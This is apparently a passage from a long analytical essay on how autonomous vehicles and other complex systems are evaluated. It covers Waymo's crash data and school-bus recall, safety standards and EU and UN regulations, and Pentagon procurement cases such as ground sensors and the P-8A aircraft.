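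Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than people driving recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The figure was 92% against all drivers, so newer cars account for little of the difference.

Waymo uses a simulated attentive driver to assess single events. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive person would have hit her at about 14. This claim concerns braking after the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have slowed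 down on seeing double-parked cars and children at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

### Cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

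Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

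| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the new software, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a second investigation, into whether the fix was adequate |

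The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo late in 2025. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. By late January, according to Blad, the count was 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta. The recall report lists only the 12 citations that Waymo linked to this fault. None of these violations led to a collision.

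Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the agency's filing.

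The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. If the fix had changed nothing and the cars had met buses equally often throughout, roughly four-fifths of the incidents would have come after it, allowing for the summer holidays. "Most" could mean about that share or barely more than half. To find out whether the rate fell, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

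At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which describes the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that six vehicles passed the bus in all.

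Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but the public figures are not enough to establish this. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company as citing more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. Human drivers cover about 9.4 billion miles a year on the area's ordinary roads, which gives roughly one violation per million miles. Waymo's 23 violations up to January also come to about one per million miles when divided by all the miles it had driven in Austin by June 2026, so its true rate up to January was higher. The human rate is also too low, because the violations are from the school district, which covers only part of the area used to count the miles.

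### Why the crash rate gave no warning

A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. Even if each of the 12 cited violations had caused an injury crash, Waymo's reduction in such crashes over 271 million miles would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. The overall crash rate measures total harm well, but it is a poor way to find a fault that occurs in one uncommon situation.

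Testers could look for this fault with a simulated bus. Each run would keep the lights flashing and the stop arm out for a minute or more, and the car would pass only if it stayed still until both signals ended. A test that ended when the car first stopped would miss the fault. A component test of the new prediction method might also miss it, because the method's predictions caused the violation only in combination with the older feature. Testers would need to vary the pattern of the lights, the traffic behind the car, and the car's position, especially where it might seem to be blocking the bus.

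Testers might need many runs to see the fault. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars encountered thousands of school buses a week, and the 12 citations came within about seven weeks. The fault may therefore have appeared in only about one encounter in 1,000, although many violations probably went uncited. At that rate, testers would need about 3,000 varied runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is practical in simulation but not on a test track.

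The software simulation would not have caught the remote worker's mistake. Testers could measure such errors by showing remote staff recordings of buses and checking their answers. A mission-level test would connect the staff to a car waiting at a real bus, under their usual workload and video delay.

Waymo has recalled its software for other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. A recall in June 2026 concerned construction zones on freeways, which Waymo's crash comparison leaves out.

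### Takeovers per mile

California has long required companies that test with a safety driver to report how often the driver takes over or the system hands back control. Miles driven per takeover is a weak measure of the whole system, because it also depends on the driver, the route and the reporting rules.

If two companies run identical software, the one that tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt will report more takeovers than the one that tells them to wait until danger is clear. A driver who isn't watching the road, like the operator before Uber's 2018 crash, may report none. Counting only the takeovers that prevented a crash would be fairer, but engineers would then have to simulate what the car would have done without the driver.

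Routes can change the figure just as much. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles downtown and one per 20,000 in the suburbs. If it drives 90% of its miles in the suburbs, it averages about 6,900 miles between takeovers. If it drives 90% of them downtown, it averages about 1,100. A company could therefore improve its figure about sixfold by moving most of its testing from downtown to the suburbs, without changing its software.

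The rules also have to define a takeover. Companies can disagree about whether to count a planned handover at the end of a test, or one that a driver makes out of politeness to another motorist. Crash statistics need a rule for cases where a driver grabs the wheel just before impact. Teoh and colleagues counted such crashes against the automation, since a company could otherwise describe them as manual driving.

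Once a company removes the safety driver, there is nobody in the car to take over. Requests for remote help are not a direct substitute for takeovers, since a car can send one while safely parked or drive into danger without sending one. Takeovers are most useful inside one company, where engineers can replay each one and look for its cause.

### Using road data to improve earlier tests

The school-bus case shows how operating data can lead to new tests. Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing stopped buses more often, traced the cause and wrote a fix, which they tested and installed on the fleet in stages. In December 2025, Waymo met with the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on different light patterns, according to Lung and Carlson. Engineers can use such data to test the component that recognizes the lights, and can recreate the encounters in simulation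 to check whether the car stays stopped. Running those tests on every release makes a later change less likely to bring the fault back.

Fleet records also show how often cars encounter stopped buses, how long perception errors last, and which parts fail together. Evaluators who argue from component scores usually have to make assumptions about these things.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the fleet's own record can't yet provide. But these crashes arose from dangers that human drivers created, so they would not include software errors such as a car stopping for a bus and then driving on because of a faulty prediction.

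The process depends on someone noticing the problem. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and NHTSA began its investigation because of a media report. Faults that leave no crash, complaint or recording can last much longer.

### Who bears the risk while the evidence accumulates

People who share the road with a driverless fleet did not agree to take part in a test. The children at Austin's bus stops could not refuse, and they had little to gain from a taxi service they weren't using. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient.

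Waymo's main reply is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. It cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. It also says it prepares a safety case before removing the human driver, so it does not first test the technology on the public. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that regulators should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by isolated incidents.

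The reply is persuasive if the cars are safer when they arrive, and the crash data now support that for Waymo in its present cities. The company had much less such evidence when it began. A lower average crash rate also doesn't justify every avoidable risk. Pausing service around school buses would have given up only a small part of the benefit, because most trips happen elsewhere or at other times.

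Waymo took that approach with the freeway fault. According to NHTSA (2026), it restricted freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the causes. The agency reports that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Restricting a fleet only where it has a known fault lets it keep running and gathering evidence elsewhere.

### New cities, new software and other companies

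A fleet's record in one city is only indirect evidence of how safely it will drive in the next. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven about 555,000 miles in Austin without a human driver and had two crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable. That is almost exactly the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from about one-eighth to almost four times the human rate. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Earlier success in Phoenix made a good result more likely, but Waymo gathered the evidence for Austin while driving among people there. None of its five areas gets much snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about how safely it drives in snow.

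Software updates create a similar gap. Waymo's figures combine every release, because dividing the miles among releases would leave too few crashes for each one. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed the school-bus fault, which the August release introduced.

Outsiders know much less about other companies. The United States has no national rule requiring driverless fleets to report their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. They found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023, but could not say whether that was high or low for the distance driven. Crash reports can also be incomplete. NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise in 2024 because the company had not fully reported a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

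*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files reports. This can show, for example, that a fleet has an unusually large share of intersection crashes, but not whether the fleet is safe, because the mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

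## What safety standards and regulations require

Before a fleet's first cars are allowed on the road, it has no operating record, so developers and authorities rely on standards and regulations. Committees of engineers write the standards, which companies mostly follow by choice, while regulations are law. Most of the main documents require evidence about the complete vehicle, though critics often complain that they check the parts and leave out the mission. Few state how well the complete vehicle must perform, and almost none require evidence from a whole mission with ordinary users and supporting systems.

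### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, deals with hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers list what could go wrong, such as unintended full braking on a motorway. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily the people involved could regain control. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. A driverless car has no driver to regain control, so its functions tend to get higher levels.

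For hardware at level D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. For software, it prescribes methods for design, review and testing instead of a target failure rate. Besides evaluating the parts, engineers must validate safety in a representative vehicle. The accepted methods include long-term driving and trials with users under real-life conditions.

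The larger gap in ISO 26262 is that it covers only hazards caused by faults. A detector that works exactly as designed but overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat has no fault. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards of this kind, along with foreseeable misuse. Vaicenavicius and colleagues say, in an analogy they admit is simplistic, that ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the driver and ISO 26262 with the safety of the more traditional electronics.

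Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test sensing, planning and actuation separately, then test the integrated system in the known hazardous scenarios. They also search for unknown ones, for example through long drives or randomized simulation. They stop when the remaining risk of the whole vehicle meets an acceptance criterion that they choose themselves.

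ISO 21448 requires developers to derive their testing targets from the crash risk they will accept, but it doesn't set any of the numbers. Suppose a developer decides that needless emergency braking may cause at most one crash in ten million kilometres, and assumes that one in 100 needless brakings causes a crash. The car may then brake needlessly at most once in 100,000 km. Driving about 300,000 km without any needless braking would support the claim that the car meets this limit, with 95% confidence.

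ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage the training and test data, test the component, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. Salay and colleagues proposed their linkage argument for the step from vehicle to component. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to connect the two levels, but it mainly covers components.

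UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case for the complete product that covers the vehicle, its operating conditions, its maintenance and the people who interact with it. An independent assessor reviews the argument. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes to consider. It deliberately sets no pass mark for performance and prescribes no particular road test, so a developer could satisfy it with many whole-mission tests or few, as long as the argument is sound.

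### Civil aviation's division of labour

Aviation has several safety standards, of which DO-178C (2011) covers airborne software. It assigns software a level from A to E based on the harm a failure could cause. Level A software must meet 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, run tests on the intended computer, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code brakes only when the wheels are down and the speed is low, the tests must include a case where changing only the wheel condition changes whether it brakes, and another where changing only the speed condition does.

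This kind of coverage is much less useful for a neural network, whose code is mostly repeated arithmetic with few decisions. Processing a single image may run almost every line, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

ARP4754B (2023) covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems. Engineers start with the aircraft's functions, divide them among systems, and assign each a level of rigour. They check that the requirements are correct and complete ("validation"), then verify the assembled systems against them. The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from the authorities' airworthiness guidance. Engineers show that a system meets this limit by analysing combinations of hardware failures, and address software errors through the assigned level of rigour instead.

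US rules also require many new aircraft types to fly at least 150 hours to show that they function reliably, or 300 hours if their turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft. Flying 300 hours without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one per 100 hours. The flights are meant to expose common problems, while the claim about a billion hours rests on analysis.

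Splitting the work in this way risks scattering the information about one function across many documents, as the 737 MAX assessment found. For the medical aircraft, DO-178C would apply to the onboard software and ARP4754B to the aircraft, but neither would cover the rescue service's dispatch software, which rounds off the coordinates.

Aviation's standard for machine learning is much less settled. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing it, as ARP6983 and ED-324, and it was still a draft in 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its own guidance in a 2024 concept paper, which describes what applicants should expect to show but is not binding.

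### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The most detailed requirements for whole vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has been in force since September 2022. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route, or in a car park. A manufacturer must have its vehicle type approved by a national authority before selling it, and the authority uses several kinds of evidence:

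- It assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, including how the manufacturer chose its scenarios and whether its own testing covers them.
- It audits the manufacturer's safety management system, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
- It runs or witnesses tests on a track and on real roads.
- It checks that any simulator behind the manufacturer's evidence is credible for that purpose.
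- After approval, it receives reports from the manufacturer on safety in service.

Simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority's tests include staying in a lane for at least five minutes beside other traffic, driving through roundabouts and roadworks, and avoiding dummy pedestrians and cyclists.

Some of these tests have exact pass marks. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

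v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the speed at which it is closing on the other vehicle, β its maximum braking, ρ its reaction time and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, the values are 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the limit is 1.64 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 metres. Braking uses about 23 of those metres and the delays use the other four. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

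In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden at first, the vehicle must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Uber's car in Tempe was travelling at about 71 km/h, above the 60 km/h limit for this requirement. A test with a standard dummy might not have exposed the software's fault either, because the fault arose with a person wheeling a bicycle.

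The authority must also feed in false signals to check how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit, and must consider the effect on human operators. This resembles the faulty-sensor test that Boeing left out for MCAS. But the model assessment report refers to a "single failure", so these tests may provide little evidence about how the vehicle reacts when fog or a shared power supply disables several units together.

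The EU regulation suggests a limit on overall risk only in a footnote, which gives about one death per ten million hours of operation. This is roughly a third of the American death rate in 2013, which was about 2.7 per ten million hours at the average speed of 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed. Demonstrating by driving that a vehicle meets the suggested limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night. The manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with human-driven vehicles doing similar work.

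### A whole trip through a car park

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, comes closer to a mission-level test. It concerns automated valet parking, in which a person leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car parks itself.

In one test, someone requests a trip at the drop-off point, and the testers wait until the car has finished driving to its parking space. In another, the car returns from the space to the user. Testers also place the smallest person the system is meant to detect around the car before it starts, and then along its path, including behind curves and at the top and bottom of ramps. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can add scenarios. Testers can run several steps within one trip, which may reveal faults that carry over from one step to the next.

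The requirement is also stricter for parking than for driving on the road. A parking car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its direction of travel, even with those that appear at the last moment. This is realistic because the manufacturer must set a maximum speed that suits the particular car park and is never above 30 km/h.

The tests don't require typical users, and a trip ends when the system switches off, so the result doesn't depend on whether the user can find the car afterwards. Still, they show that a regulation can prescribe a test of a nearly complete mission when the operating conditions are narrow. The Commission limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year and has chosen to lift that limit first for valet parking.

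### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved two closely matching sets of requirements for automated driving systems, one under a 1958 international agreement and the other under a 1998 agreement. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald, countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

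The first set was not yet in force in October 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), a six-month period for objections began on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 member countries (at least 13) object. All the countries that voted in June supported it, so a block looks unlikely, and the regulation could take effect at the end of January 2027. The second set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law.

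The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety management system and a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor may review it under the GTR. Manufacturers must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft GTR, adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

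UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must at least match a competent human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but nobody has the mileage records needed to quantify it.

At a March 2026 session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A separate guidance document is meant to explain how authorities should interpret the requirements and what evidence they should expect. It was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

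### The documents side by side

| Document | What it requires of components | What it requires of the whole system | Numerical pass mark | Who runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware analysis, software tests | Integration tests and safety validation in a vehicle | Targets for random hardware failures only | Suppliers and carmaker |
| ISO 21448 | Separate tests of sensing, planning and actuation | Tests in known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Chosen by the developer | Developer |
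| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data management, tests and a safety argument for AI | A link to the vehicle's safety requirements | Chosen by the developer | Developer |
| UL 4600 | Whatever evidence the safety case relies on | A safety case for the complete product | None | Developer; an independent assessor reviews the case |
| DO-178C | Tests against requirements, coverage of the code | Nothing beyond the software on its computer | Coverage targets, but no failure rate | Software developer |
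| ARP4754B | Requirements and a level of rigour for each system | Checks of the aircraft's requirements and of the integrated systems | None of its own; airworthiness guidance supplies one | Aircraft developer; authorities also take part in flight tests |
| EU 2022/1426 | Simulated faults in individual units | Safety assessment, audit, track and road tests, reports from service | For some manoeuvres; only a suggestion for deaths | Manufacturer; the authority also runs or witnesses tests |
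| UN rules | Whatever evidence the safety case relies on | Safety case, audit, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring | Little reliance on fixed marks | Manufacturer; authority or assessor reviews and may ask for more |

DO-178C is the only document in the table that the complaint describes well, but aviation also uses ARP4754B and flight tests to cover the whole aircraft. The table's last two columns matter more because they show that when a document requires evidence about the whole system, the developer usually chooses the pass mark and runs most of the tests.

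### Why the documents stop where they do

A supplier of radars or detectors may sell the same part to several carmakers, and often has to finish its safety work before any of their vehicles exist. ISO 26262 therefore allows the supplier to develop the part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the future vehicle and shows that the part is safe if they hold, and the carmaker later checks them against the real vehicle. Suppose a supplier tests a detector with the camera 1.4 metres above the road, and a customer mounts the camera at 2.5 metres on a lorry. The supplier's results are still correct for a camera at 1.4 metres, but they don't show that the detector is safe on the lorry.

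Salay and colleagues state a similar assumption explicitly in their template. The claim about a perception component holds only if all the other components work as designed. The EU rules require the manufacturer to check that they do in the finished vehicle. The manufacturer's safety management arrangements originally had to cover its suppliers, but since March 2026 they have had to cover every organization involved in developing, making or deploying the system.

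Repeatability is another reason, because no two drives through ordinary traffic are the same. The first method that ISO 26262 lists for validating a vehicle is a repeatable test with set procedures and pass criteria. The EU rules require authorities to record their test settings so that others can repeat the test. We can reasonably infer that mutual recognition adds to the pressure, although no committee document cited here gives it as the motive. If 61 other countries must accept one authority's approval, they will want a test that gives the same result wherever it is run.

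Cost is another reason to evaluate components. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that developers can reuse component analyses after a change that would, in principle, require them to restart road testing.

It is hard to agree on a pass mark for open-ended conditions, and harder to check that a system meets it. The aviation committee behind DO-178C considered methods for estimating how often software fails and decided that none could give enough confidence at the levels required. DO-178C therefore contains no error rates and warns against treating a software level as one. The EU's drafters gave a number, but they put it in a footnote and let manufacturers use a different one. The UN drafters rely mainly on other evidence.

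Developers can also train for a fixed test, much as two models in the openpilot comparison had trained in a benchmark's own simulator. Under the EU rules, the authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, and can add scenarios. The stated purpose is to cover the relevant conditions adequately, but this presumably also makes the test harder to rehearse. The kinds of manoeuvre are still public, so a developer can practise all of them.

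Some standards are designed to govern how engineers work. DO-178C, for example, sets out what developers should plan, review, trace and test, whatever the software does. A process standard can apply to a braking system, an autopilot or products not yet invented. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), makes a similar case for the UN rules, describing them as technology-neutral and not tied to one use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have caused confusion and extra work for developers.

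### The defence and the critics' answer

The best argument for relying on process, safety cases and monitoring is that a standard driving test can't be long enough to prove a death rate, and a short one would miss rare faults. Ten scripted encounters with a school bus would have had about a 1% chance of revealing Waymo's fault. Auditors can instead check whether the company would notice such a fault, trace its cause and test the fix. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the proposal, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety".

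Defenders of process standards can also point to airliners, which have become extremely safe under a system built largely on process and analysis. That record is evidence for the standards, but it also depends on slow design changes, trained pilots who supervise the automation, and investigators who feed the lessons of each accident back into the rules. A driverless fleet has no pilot and may receive new software every few weeks, so the airliner record is stronger evidence for the whole aviation system than for process standards alone.

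Critics answer that a good process is only indirect evidence about the product. Littlewood and Strigini would count a developer's record as evidence only if its earlier, similar products had proved reliable. A company's first driverless car has no such history, however well the company documents its work.

A safety case also depends heavily on the people who review it. Two authorities could read the same argument and disagree about whether it is sufficient, and under mutual recognition, approval from the more lenient one could open the market in every member country. This is an inference from how the 1958 agreement works, since there are no approvals under the new rules to compare. The guidance document may narrow the differences. China has told the UN working party that more needs to be done and that its own regulation will build on the second set of UN rules with more detailed provisions.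 FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

One modest proposal is to add a few whole-system tests, each covering a complete mission, to the audits and scripted manoeuvres, to find common faults between systems. The valet-parking rules suggest that this is practical. For a driverless taxi, such a test would begin when a passenger books a ride and end when that passenger is safely on the pavement, with remote staff working under their normal load. The EU rules already require the manufacturer's analysis to consider mistakes by remote staff. But for the required tests, they mention only cases such as a remote operator overriding the system or being absent, not an operator giving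 it a wrong answer, as happened in Austin.

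## Why purchase contracts leave out mission-level tests

A buyer can ask for more than a regulator does, because it can refuse to pay. A rescue service ordering the medical aircraft could make the whole price depend on casualties getting help in time. But contracts for complicated machines often tie payment to technical specifications instead. The US Department of Defense provides the best-documented examples, because its operational-test office published frank reports on its purchases for decades.

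### From a requirement to a payment

In the American system, military users describe what they need, and officials turn this into a requirements document. Its most important entries are key performance parameters, such as range or payload, followed by key system attributes. Each has a threshold, the lowest acceptable value. The programme office then writes a specification, which becomes part of the contract and states how to check each entry: by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

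When the contractor delivers, a government representative checks the results and signs for the goods. Under a typical fixed-price contract, this acceptance transfers ownership, and the government must pay whatever it didn't pay at earlier milestones. Afterwards it can reject the goods only in a few circumstances, such as fraud or a defect that a reasonable inspection would have missed. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, which is common for new designs, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs even if the design performs worse than expected.

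Government testers run operational tests later, often on equipment the government has already accepted. US law requires such a test before a major weapon goes into full-rate production. The result can change how many more units the Defense Department buys, but it usually doesn't change what the department pays for those already delivered.

The same could happen with the medical aircraft. The rescue service wants casualties to get help in time, so its engineers require the aircraft to drop a kit within five metres of a given point. The contractor drops 20 kits at a marked spot, all of them land close enough, and the service pays. If the dispatch software then rounds off a coordinate and sends the aircraft to the wrong side of a ridge, the contractor has still delivered what the service ordered.

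Contracts favour technical requirements like this one because they are easy to check. A supplier can prove in an afternoon that its product meets them. Lambrecht and Simpson point out that such requirements leave out tactics, training, unit organization, integration with other equipment, and changing threats. A supplier can't build most of these into its product, even if the mission depends on them.

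Other official documents seldom supply mission metrics either. Each programme has "critical operational issues", the questions that its operational test must answer, but Lambrecht and Simpson find that these generally restate the technical requirements. Military units have lists of essential tasks, but these training standards are subjective and hard to quantify. Testers therefore have to devise mission metrics without "creating new requirements", as Lambrecht and Simpson put it. A contractor that has priced its work on one set of targets can reasonably object to a different set two years later.

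### Ground sensors that were reliable but of little use

Lambrecht and Simpson cite two ground sensors as meeting every requirement without being useful. Both came from Future Combat Systems, an Army modernization programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Soldiers placed "tactical" sensors around a base to detect people and vehicles, and left "urban" sensors in buildings and tunnels. After the cancellation, the Army kept developing both for its infantry brigades.

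The first operational test, in 2009, went badly. DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Increment 1 Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)* lists poor connections, short range, poor images and frequent breakdowns. The contractor made improvements, and in September 2010 an infantry battalion used the sensors in three 96-hour exercises. The reliability figures come from DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)*:

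| Sensor | Average hours between | Required | 2010 user test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Failures that stop the system | 127 | 308 |
| Tactical | Failures that degrade it | 32 | 308 |
| Urban | Failures that stop the system | 105 | 157 |
| Urban | Failures that degrade it | 26 | 79 |

Both sensors met all their reliability requirements, but DOT&E concluded that they had "little tactical utility". The images were often too dark or blurry to use. The sensors were heavy, hard to hide and limited to line of sight, and soldiers had trouble connecting them to the network kit on their vehicles. DOT&E reported that the kit forwarded only five of about 4,000 sensor images to higher headquarters.

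These reports support a narrower claim than Lambrecht and Simpson's, that the sensors met their reliability requirements but not necessarily all the others. The urban sensor had missed one of its reliability targets in a developmental test two months earlier. But a buyer who looked only at hours between failures would have seen a year of excellent progress and no reason to stop.

Equipment could pass the test. DOT&E's *E-IBCT*, an overview of all the equipment in the exercise, rates a small ground robot useful and reliable enough to give to troops. The Pentagon dropped the sensors in early 2011, before the Army had equipped its other brigades with them. The mission-level test therefore worked as intended, although the Army had already paid to develop the sensors.

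### The P-8A patrol aircraft

The P-8A Poseidon has a human crew, but its purchase shows the same mechanism on a much larger scale. Boeing based it on the 737 airliner, and the US Navy uses it mainly to find and sink submarines. The Department of Defense's *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), a progress report to Congress, said the aircraft was on track to meet all its key performance parameters. In early 2014 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, flew on one and said it was exceeding them "by a wide margin", according to *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes*.

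That same month, the Pentagon's chief operational tester, Michael Gilmore, reported that the aircraft was not effective for two missions. Australian Aviation quotes him as naming intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as one and wide-area search for submarines as the other.

Harris and Gilmore could both be right. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report*, Gilmore explains that a P-8A could meet every threshold for its key parameters and attributes and still have serious shortfalls on its missions. In the extreme case, a contractor could meet them all with an aircraft that had no mission capability. The aircraft would have to be reliable, have radios and self-protection, and carry weapons and sonobuoys (floating listening devices) over the specified distances, but it would not have to find a submarine. Gilmore adds that compliance with these parameters typically drives programme reviews,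 so officials could make early decisions without knowing whether the aircraft could do its main job.

The real aircraft was far better than that. The Navy flew it on 93 test missions, and DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* reports that its flight performance met or exceeded requirements. Crews aborted only 1.6% of flights after takeoff. The P-8A could hunt a submarine about as well as the older P-3C when other information had already narrowed the search to a small area. But it had no equivalent of the P-3C's wide-area acoustic search, and problems with its radar, sensors and data links kept it from doing intelligence work well.

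Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, told Congress that Gilmore's report was factually correct but ignored the plan to field some capabilities early and add others in stages. This is a reasonable way to buy an aircraft, because crews get something useful years sooner. But the next year's edition of DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* notes that the first stage's baseline and requirements documents originally included wide-area search. DOT&E had reported earlier that the Navy waived it for the initial operational test. So the key parameters explain only part of the problem, because the Navy had included one of the missing abilities in its requirements and then postponed it.

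The P-8A improved gradually in later tests. By 2014 it could attack ships effectively with missiles but was still not effective for intelligence work. In 2015 DOT&E credited it with an early wide-area search ability similar to the P-3C's. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft (MMA)*, from 2018, still describes the intelligence mission as limited by the aircraft's sensors. The Navy couldn't finish testing the wide-area search that year because no submarine was available as a target. Upgrades have continued, and The Aviationist's *The U.S. Navy Declares IOC for P-8A Poseidon Increment 3 Block 2* (2026) reports that the latest one is ready for initial use.

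### Who controls the result, and when it arrives

No supplier controls the outcome of a whole mission. If Boeing's payment had depended on the 2018 search test, the company would have gone unpaid because the Navy had no submarine to spare. The ground sensors depended on radios from another programme, which was running months late. A supplier held responsible for other people's equipment will refuse the contract or charge heavily for the risk.

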